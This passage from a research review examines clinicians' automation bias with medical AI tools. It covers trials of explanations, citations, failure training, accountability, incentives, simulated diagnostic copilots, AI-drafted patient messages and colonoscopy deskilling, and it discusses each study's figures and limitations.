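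The list's poor result is surprising because considering several diagnoses is standard medical practice. In three of the seven cases where the list's first diagnosis was wrong, the second was right. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete, so doctors stop looking for others. This is a reason for caution about Xu and colleagues' proposal that an AI should add conditions for the clinician to consider, although clinicians in that design would give their own diagnosis first.

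#### What may account for the difference

The disagreement is smaller when only wrong advice is compared. Heatmaps did not significantly help clinicians resist a biased model, and written reasoning did not visibly help radiologists reject GPT-4's wrong diagnoses more often than a short answer did. Spitzer and colleagues' main result combines right and wrong advice, while the best-known result from Jabbour and colleagues' trial comes from the biased model alone.

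The trials also differed in their explanations, participants and model errors, any of which could have affected the results. A heatmap shows where a model found something, but the clinician has to guess what it found. Written reasoning names findings that a radiologist can look for on the scan. Radiologists also interpret images for a living, while hospital physicians usually don't. Jabbour and colleagues built a consistent bias into their model, whereas GPT-4 made various mistakes of its own. No trial has varied these factors one at a time, so it is impossible to tell which matters most.

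Other experiments mostly support the less hopeful reading. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave some radiologists either a heatmap or a heatmap with a chart of the features behind the AI's suggestion, and neither made a significant difference. Radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where it was available but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%, so the chart had little chance to influence them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the further gain was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

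*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice drawn from several kinds of data, more clearly separates the two parts of appropriate reliance, following correct advice and overriding wrong advice. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

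One reason may be that an LLM can write a persuasive case for a wrong answer. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, the step-by-step reasoning presented with wrong diagnoses was always flawed, but radiologists still followed three in ten of those diagnoses.

### When the citation seems to fit

Citations might work better because a doctor can check the AI's answer against a source that the AI did not write. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw an LLM's answer with links to guidelines, textbooks or case reports, judged whether each source supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

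The citations were a fairly good guide to whether the LLM was right. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one source supportive, the LLM's answer was correct 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. The other 7.1% of the answers that seemed well supported were dangerous because they were wrong.

| | Physician found a citation supportive | Physician found none supportive |
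|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, LLM right: switched to the LLM's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, LLM wrong: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who started with the right answer and then saw a wrong one with a source that appeared to support it gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases. This happened even though they had recorded their own judgment first and had to assess the sources one by one, which is a form of forced reflection.

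These figures don't prove that the citations caused the switches. A physician who already finds the LLM's answer convincing will probably judge its sources more favorably, and some wrong answers are more plausible than others even without a source. The second row of the table also contains only 48 decisions. To measure the effect of the citations, researchers would have to show the same wrong answers with and without sources and randomly assign physicians to one version.

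## Experiments on training, accountability and incentives

The dermatology physicians who gave up a right answer for a wrong one with a plausible citation knew enough to answer correctly. Their mistake was in how they handled the AI's answer. Training, accountability and incentives are meant to change how people handle such answers, and a hospital can introduce all three without waiting for a vendor to redesign its software.

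"Training" can mean at least three things. An AI-literacy course teaches how a tool works, what it does well and how to phrase a request. A lesson on automation bias teaches that people tend to defer to machines and describes the errors that result. Failure training has people work with a tool while it makes mistakes, so that they experience its failures firsthand. A doctor can know a lot about LLMs without ever having caught one making an error, so evidence that one kind of training works is only weak evidence that the others do.

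### Knowing that the aid can fail

Simply knowing that an aid can be wrong seems to do little to prevent complacency. In the flight simulation described in *Automation*, students were told at the start that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always accurate. Six times, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.9 of these six instructions, and only one student followed none. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%.

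In a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick of people working alone or in two-person crews, training focused on automation bias and its typical errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors. One plausible reason is that seeing a wrong instruction on the screen can remind people of their training, while an event the system misses gives them no such reminder. If the same is true of radiologists, a course on automation bias might help them question a mark on a healthy lung but not find a tumour that the AI left unmarked.

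This result seems to conflict with the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. Both can be true if "prevent" means "eliminate", since half of the problem remained after the lesson. Crews also made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, so adding a second reviewer may not solve the problem in a hospital.

### Practising with an aid that fails

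The best evidence for failure training comes from a laboratory in Berlin, where Bahner and colleagues had engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, as in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected faults, so that nobody could overlook the misses. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly throughout practice.

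The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Practised with missed faults | Received only the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about three-quarters | about three-quarters |

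Experience of missed faults had a large effect on omission errors. Students with this experience also looked at the instruments about a third more often while the aid reported no faults. But they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students and were just as likely to follow the false diagnosis.

Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by the same laboratory that found the opposite pattern. In that experiment, the aid gave false diagnoses during practice. Trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they watched the instruments no more closely when the aid was silent. People apparently learn to distrust the function that failed and go on trusting the rest of the system. An AI scribe that invents a drug in a training session may therefore teach doctors to look for invented drugs but not for missing ones, so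 a good course would have to include both kinds of error.

In the follow-up experiment, students who caught the false diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% among those who followed it. This suggests that people who check thoroughly are much less likely to be misled. Yet about a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it, so here too some people looked at the evidence without taking it in.

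The second row of the table shows that students who had received only the warning did badly on the first missed fault but nearly as well as the others on the second, so one failure during the real task taught them about as much as the practice had. The argument for failure training is that staff learn the lesson before a patient is harmed. In a hospital, the first failure may also go unnoticed, because a cancer that both the AI and the radiologist have missed can stay hidden for a year or more.

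The analysis included only 23 students, and each saw just one false diagnosis. They were tested immediately after the practice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last through several months of hospital work with a tool that works correctly.

### A trial of physicians with 20 hours of AI training

AI-literacy courses are the training hospitals are most likely to offer, and one trial shows their limits. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, involved 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

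Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, with conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o available. The researchers gave 22 physicians unaltered recommendations and gave the other 22 recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes. Opening the recommendations was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group did so. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in then scored the answers for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

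| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The model-adjusted differences are somewhat larger than the gaps between the raw averages. The raw gap of 11.6 points understates the effect of a single flawed recommendation, because half of the vignettes in the second group had sound advice. If scores on those were unaffected, physicians lost an average of about 23 points on each vignette with flawed advice. Some physicians never opened the advice, so the loss must have been greater still among those who read it.

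These physicians had spent 20 hours learning about LLMs, including how to judge their output, but flawed advice still badly damaged their work, so the training was not sufficient. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained physicians for comparison. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or many more.

The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much of the 14-point difference was harm from bad advice and how much was the loss of help from good advice, which the comparison group had on all six vignettes. If the same physicians would have scored 78% without ChatGPT, sound advice added about 7 points and the half-flawed set took away about 5. If they would have scored only 70%, even the half-flawed set left them slightly better off than no advice.

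Physicians trained in AI still seem to make some errors that a cue could prevent. In the same group's later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, confidence signals raised the scores of physicians who had all had AI training.

#### Would any wrong advice have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. A doctor who reads a consultant's letter containing a mistake will probably also do worse than a doctor who reads a correct one, and nobody would call that automation bias.

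The objection is right about the label, because the trial did not measure how much weight the advice deserved. To show that it mattered that the advice came from a machine, the researchers would have needed a third group that saw the same flawed recommendations attributed to a colleague.

The objection is less reassuring about safety. A wrong diagnosis harms the patient just as much even if a bad letter could also have caused it, and a single LLM can give the same bad advice to many doctors. These physicians also had access to conventional resources, had taken a course in critical evaluation, and had reason to expect that ChatGPT might make mistakes.

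The objection does matter for deciding what to teach. If doctors give too much weight to any confident recommendation, a course on how LLMs work addresses the wrong problem. They may instead need practice in checking advice from any source against the patient in front of them.

#### The missing trial

No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to receive or not receive training in recognising AI errors. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* cannot show what training adds, because all 60 of its physicians had received AI training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) reports a pilot in which second-year medical students who had not yet begun clinical placements heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. The format is sensible, but a pilot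 with students cannot establish whether the training would help qualified clinicians catch more errors.

The 2023 mammography experiment randomly assigned some radiologists to watch a video about AI's pitfalls and found no clear benefit. But watching a video is very different from practising on real mistakes. Simulator training like that which airlines give pilots may work better, but the case for it in medicine currently depends largely on studies of engineering students working with simulated spacecraft.

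### What physicians learn from outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether daily work could make up for a lack of formal training, using 223 physicians recruited online. Clinicians who follow a bad tool might eventually stop believing it as they see patients do worse than it predicted.

The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to recovery. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect.

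| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Effective drug:* share treated | 89% | 56% | n/a |
| *Effective drug:* judged effectiveness, 0 to 100 | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| *Useless drug:* share treated | 78% | 37% | n/a |
| *Useless drug:* judged effectiveness, 0 to 100 | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

After 60 patients, the physicians still believed that the drug worked better for the patients whom the AI had called highly sensitive. In the second experiment, they also believed that an ineffective drug was moderately effective. The 105 physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5, which is above neutral. The second experiment did not measure this, so the finding that physicians still rated the AI as reliable applies to fewer than half of the 223 physicians.

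#### How following the label can make it look right

The physicians' decisions probably helped hide the mistake. In the first experiment, the average physician gave the effective drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients but to only 17 of the 30 others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover. A physician who kept a rough count of recoveries under each label would have concluded that the AI was right, although the whole difference came from who had received the drug. To find the error, the physician had to compare treated patients across the two labels.

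This doesn't explain the second experiment, in which both groups recovered equally often. Physicians there had too few comparisons, because the average physician withheld the drug from only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients and mostly saw people who took it and got better. Vinas and colleagues call the resulting belief an illusion of causality, which arises easily when both the treatment and the recovery are common.

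A hospital's records can mislead in the same way. If an AI marks some patients as likely to benefit from intensive care and doctors admit them more readily, those patients may do better because they were admitted, and the AI's prediction will seem accurate. An auditor or statistician, rather than a doctor between appointments, needs to compile and compare the outcomes properly before anyone can learn from them.

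#### Bias or reasonable deference

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have had good reason to rely on the label. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, the drug or how the AI had been tested. Medical training also teaches doctors to work within established classifications and not to abandon them after a few dozen patients. A physician who assumed that the AI had been validated on thousands of cases could reasonably give more weight to the label than to 60 outcomes.

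That defence works better for the decision to treat than for the final judgment. For the final judgment, the researchers asked how effective the drug had been, and the outcomes were the only evidence the physicians had. But the conditions were artificial, because participants worked without a medical history, test results or a colleague to ask. Their profession was also self-reported.

The results also lend some support to the objection by Zwaan and colleagues. Vinas and her team had run much the same task in 2025 with members of the public, without describing the labels as the work of an AI, and found the same pattern. So any label may influence people, whether or not it is attributed to an AI. Neither experiment with physicians included labels from a human expert, which would have helped to separate the effect of having a label from the effect of attributing it to an AI.

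In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI in general nor their ratings of this AI predicted how often they gave the drug. Physicians who describe themselves as sceptical may follow a tool's labels as readily as enthusiasts do, so a hospital that uses a staff survey to look for complacency may miss it.

The physicians did not work out the AI's error from 60 outcomes, whereas the Berlin students learned from two missed faults, perhaps because their failure was clearer. An experimenter told the students how many faults they had detected, while the physicians saw only whether each patient recovered, and a single recovery never proves a label wrong. People seem to learn about an AI's errors from experience mainly when somebody or something points them out.

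### Holding people accountable

Accountability should give clinicians a stronger reason to check an AI tool's output, and experiments with students suggest it can reduce errors. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance.

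In a separate experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that hospitals should avoid holding radiologists accountable mainly for reporting speed. A department that reviews turnaround times every week but missed findings only once a year is doing that, regardless of its AI policy.

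Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots of airline-type "glass-cockpit" aircraft fly simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors. Telling some of the pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. The researchers then compared the pilots by how accountable they felt, and found that those who felt responsible for their performance and their use of the automation checked it more.

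The pilots' result is probably a better guide to medicine than the students'. Students in an experiment normally answer to nobody, so an interview about their decisions is a real change. Pilots already answer for everyone on board, and doctors already answer for their patients to a regulator and sometimes to a court, so another reminder that they are accountable may add very little.

The researchers found the link between feeling accountable and checking more only after the experiment, by comparing pilots who already differed. It therefore does not show that hospitals would increase checking by cultivating a personal sense of responsibility. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case a campaign to make everyone feel accountable would not change how much they check.

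Accountability can also make clinicians too quick to defer to AI. Fear of legal consequences may be one reason so many primary care physicians changed their decisions when an AI recommended treatment or referral. If doctors must explain every decision to overrule the AI but never a decision to follow it, following it is easier. Requiring a reason in both cases would be fairer but would take more time.

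### Paying for accuracy and reporting mistakes at once

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports one of the clearest improvements from any measure against overreliance, although its participants were not clinicians. They answered reasoning problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer, and could consult an AI chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give wrong answers to some of the questions, about half judging by the published averages, and right answers to the rest.

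Their third study involved 450 people recruited online. A control group simply answered the questions. The others earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had got it right.

| | Control group | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed the chatbot's answer when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
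| Correct answers, chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct answers, chatbot right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct answers, no chatbot available | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The top two rows count only questions on which people opened the chatbot. On these questions, people got better at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, which is rare. Unlike the forced reflection in the nutrition experiment, incentives and feedback did not seem to make people override more correct answers as they corrected more wrong ones. If that pattern held elsewhere, incentives and feedback would help however accurate the AI was.

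Even so, people given incentives and feedback followed most of the wrong AI answers they looked up. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of constructing one's own.

As the bottom row of the table shows, incentives and feedback raised accuracy by about 22 points when there was no chatbot, but by only 15 points when the chatbot was wrong. People may have tried harder at everything without getting better at resisting the AI. In the control group, accuracy was about 12 points lower with a wrong chatbot than with no chatbot, and in the motivated group it was about 19 points lower. The larger drop could be chance, because each person answered just one question without the chatbot, but there is no sign that incentives and feedback reduced the harm from a wrong chatbot.

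This hardly matters to a patient who gets a correct answer, but it matters for predicting what would happen in a hospital. People recruited online to solve puzzles have plenty of effort to spare, while a radiologist in the tenth hour of a shift may not.

The study also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, because the same people received both. The maze experiments found that higher pay alone reduced overreliance, but feedback probably contributed substantially here. The chatbot gave many wrong answers on the test, so people who followed it and immediately read "incorrect" would soon learn to be careful. If a tool rarely errs, the same feedback would mostly encourage people to follow it.

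Participants were more confident when the chatbot was available (82%) than when it was not (78%), and their confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong. They therefore could not have relied on their own doubt to catch its errors, and they would have answered an "are you sure?" prompt much the same way when it was wrong as when it was right.

In another of Shaw and Nave's studies, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot once they had opened it. The physicians' ratings in the Lyndsay syndrome experiment showed no such relationship. The tasks differ too much to say why, but sceptics may be able to act on their doubts only when they can work out the answer themselves, as they can with a puzzle but not with a disease they don't know.

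Paying doctors for each correct diagnosis is hardly practical, because the right answer often isn't known until a biopsy weeks later, and sometimes is never known. Doctors might also start to avoid difficult patients. Prompt feedback is more realistic, particularly with planted errors, because the hospital already knows the right answer and can tell reviewers the same day if they missed one.

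## Evidence from realistic simulations and routine care

Most of the experiments so far were short and used an AI that was often wrong, whereas complacency probably develops over months of busy work with a tool that is nearly always right. Studies of routine care take place under those conditions. But they usually lack a known right answer for each case, because nobody planted the errors, and they often lack random assignment, because hospitals tend to introduce a tool everywhere at once.

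Realistic simulations fall between written-case experiments and studies of routine care. The researchers still know the right answers, but participants hold a conversation or work through an inbox instead of reading a written case. Simulations and studies of routine care mostly measure how often clinicians miss errors or how their work changes, and provide little evidence about which countermeasures help.

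### A copilot in simulated consultations

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family physicians from Madrid hold 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. An LLM played each patient, working from one of 40 deliberately difficult cases, and answered only what the physician asked. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, a separate AI copilot listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. Physicians had no copilot in the other 120, and they could not look anything up in either condition. At the end of each consultation, they submitted up to three diagnoses.

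With the copilot, the three listed diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it, an adjusted difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The first diagnosis on the list was right in 57% of consultations with the copilot and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took 35 seconds longer on average with the copilot.

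In 51 of the assisted consultations, the diagnosis that the copilot presented as most likely was wrong, and the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of them (57%). The copilot also ran in the background of the unassisted consultations, where physicians couldn't see its suggestions. It was wrong in 47 of those, and the physician's first diagnosis still matched its suggestion in 19 (40%), apparently because misleading symptoms led both to the same error. Only the difference between the two rates can be due to seeing the suggestion. After adjustment, that difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points fewer matches to 36.8 points more, so the study doesn't establish that the copilot caused any overreliance.

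The published totals also allow a rough count of how often the first diagnosis was right, assuming a right diagnosis always counted as a match when the copilot was also right.

| First diagnosis right | With copilot | Without copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's suggestion right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Copilot's suggestion wrong | 6 of 51 (12%) | 14 of 47 (30%) |

By this count, seeing the suggestion helped by about 18 points when it was right and hurt by about 18 points when it was wrong. The physicians benefited overall because the copilot was right more often than not. The counts are small and don't account for differences between physicians or cases, but wrong suggestions appear more harmful in them than in the matching figures alone.

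The benefit also varied with case difficulty. Assistance raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points in the easiest. Some of this pattern comes from the way Cusacovich and colleagues ranked the cases, which was by how badly unassisted physicians had done on them. A case on which those physicians were merely unlucky would look both hard and greatly improved by the copilot. The comparison also favors the tool because, in practice, a doctor without AI can consult a reference site. The copilot's maker, Medsys AI, is among the authors' affiliations.

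Another simulation used recordings of real patients and a working AI that made its own mistakes. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, asked 22 endoscopists to judge 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. When endoscopists had been right without the AI and the AI was wrong, they switched to a wrong diagnosis in 20 of 70 cases. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they corrected only 86 of 240 diagnoses, leaving 154 wrong. As in the Guangzhou lung trial, rejecting good advice accounted for more wrong answers than accepting bad advice did.

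### Planted errors in a simulated inbox

Editing AI-drafted replies to patients is a purer test of checking than making a diagnosis, because the physician's main job is to review text that is usually fine. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelt the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency, as a stomach bug.

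In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. At least 13 physicians (65%) missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only five addressed a child's ketoacidosis.

Those two ranges imply that at least a fifth of the physicians edited the draft but left the error in, since at least 65% missed an error and at most 45% sent the draft unedited. They may have softened the tone or cut a sentence. A hospital that counts every edited draft as checked would have included these drafts despite the missed errors.

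Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have lowered the physicians' vigilance. This is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because the number of sound drafts did not vary. The study also had no group that wrote replies from scratch. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis without AI, and in those cases the draft did no additional harm. The misspelt medicine is a clearer failure of review, because the physician only had to notice a mistake already on the screen.

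In a survey after the simulation, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. They may have been more vigilant in the simulation than they would be at work, because they knew that researchers would examine their edits and because more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty.

### What happens to AI drafts in use

In live inboxes, staff leave most AI-drafted replies to patients unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed ten months of audit logs from 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. Better prompts raised use from 12% to 20%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. It also reports low uptake in live pilots and finds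 that clinicians nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it.

Low use is some protection against bad drafts, but it isn't evidence of careful checking. Staff may discard a draft because it is too long or because the message needs no answer. Audit logs record whether someone used a draft, not whether it was right, so they don't reveal errors in the drafts staff sent.

A Dartmouth team compared AI drafts with the replies physicians had written in more than 146,000 patient portal conversations. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed clinical context. According to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, they also skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. These findings give an idea of how much editing the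 drafts need, but not how much a busy physician would do, because nobody edited the drafts in this comparison.

The best evidence on AI-written notes concerns workload. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, reviewed 21 studies with 2,885 health professionals. AI scribes reduced some measures of workload and burnout, though mainly among volunteers who had adopted them early. None of the studies used a validated instrument to measure complacency or the burden of checking.

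That gap makes the reported improvements in workload harder to interpret. A doctor may feel less tired because the scribe has taken over the typing, or because she has stopped comparing the note with what the patient said, and a workload questionnaire would show the same improvement in either case. Published counts of errors left in signed AI notes are hard to find. Until more are published, collections of individual mistakes such as Healthwatch England's will have more influence than they should.

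### Why agreement does not reveal complacency

Health systems have plenty of data on how often clinicians agree with AI tools. The largest example comes from virtual primary care, where software interviewed patients and gave clinicians a list of possible diagnoses. Clinicians chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of 102,059 encounters and the top one in 60.9%, according to the systematic review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026).

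The 84.2% figure could reflect the AI's accuracy or clinicians' excessive trust in it, because clinicians could see the list before they decided and most encounters had no independent diagnosis. Two hypothetical services with 1,000 encounters each show the problem.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's list contains the right diagnosis | 842 | 700 |
| Clinician picks from the list when it contains the right diagnosis | 842 | 589 |
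| Clinician picks from the list when it doesn't | 0 | 253 |
| Agreement | 84.2% | 84.2% |

Services A and B have identical agreement rates. In Service A, clinicians use the AI's list exactly when they should. In Service B, they pick from it at the same rate whether it is right or wrong, and 253 patients get a wrong diagnosis that the AI suggested.

Disagreement is not a reliable sign of vigilance either. Ba Srada and colleagues also describe 461 virtual urgent care visits in which the AI and the physician agreed on only 56.8% of recommendations. When they differed, reviewers more often preferred the AI's recommendation (20.8% of all visits) than the physician's (11.3%). These figures may favour the AI, because the reviewers knew which recommendation came from the AI and the study excluded cases in which the AI had low confidence. It is also unclear whether the physicians saw the AI's recommendations.

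The copilot study suggests a better use of agreement data. A virtual care service could hide the AI's list in a small random sample of encounters and compare how often clinicians' diagnoses appear on it when they can and can't see it. The difference would show how much the list influences them. To tell whether that influence is harmful, someone would still need to establish the right diagnosis in the encounters where the two groups differ.

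### Colonoscopy without the AI

Long use of a tool may also change how clinicians work when it is off, which is hard to study in a short experiment. In the Barrett's videos, taking the AI away lowered endoscopists' confidence but not their accuracy, though they had used it for only one round of videos.

The best-known evidence on longer use comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspected polyps on the screen, and the date of each examination then determined whether they used it. Zhou (2025) gives the main results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In the three months before the AI was introduced, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4%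 of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

#### Objections to the comparison

A before-and-after design cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes over the same period, such as a heavier workload. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas even if AI had not been introduced.

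The examinations that did use the AI lend this some support. Their detection rate was 25.3% (186 of 734), according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*. The same centres had achieved 28.4% before they had any AI. If the tool helps at all, something else seems to have lowered detection in all examinations, and part of the 6-point fall would then not be due to lost skill. Alternatively, the endoscopists may have become less attentive in every examination. The difference of about 3 points is also small enough that it could be due to chance.

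Zhou raises the mix of patients as a concern, and it is unclear how the centres selected those examined without AI in the later period. But the share of women fell from 62% to 55%, which should have raised the detection rate because men are more likely to have adenomas. The study also doesn't report withdrawal time (how long endoscopists spend inspecting the bowel while pulling the scope out). Without it, readers can't tell whether endoscopists were looking for less time or looking less well.

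The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as seeing a "genuine change in behavior", because the fall appeared in several centres and among most endoscopists. This support is weaker than it sounds, because the average endoscopist contributed only about 42 colonoscopies before the AI and 34 after, too few for an individual change to mean much. The researchers also found a larger fall in centres with higher starting rates. Chance alone would tend to produce this pattern, since a centre whose rate was high by luck in the first period will usually have a lower rate in the next.

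Osmani also doubts that a doctor with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. It seems more likely that endoscopists got into the habit of waiting for the AI's marker and searched less actively when there was none. That would be closer to complacency than to deskilling, and it might reverse quickly. Budzyń and colleagues replied to letters about the study, describing their own work as hypothesis-generating and calling for rigorous trials. Their reply was printed alongside a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

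#### Later studies

Two later studies did not find the same fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory result.

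| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. For the experienced endoscopists, who most closely match those in Poland, the confidence interval still includes a fall of about 5 points. The AI also had not improved their detection, so they may never have come to depend on it. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The study also would not have counted a decline in finding the smallest polyps.

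Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish endoscopists were still using the AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it.

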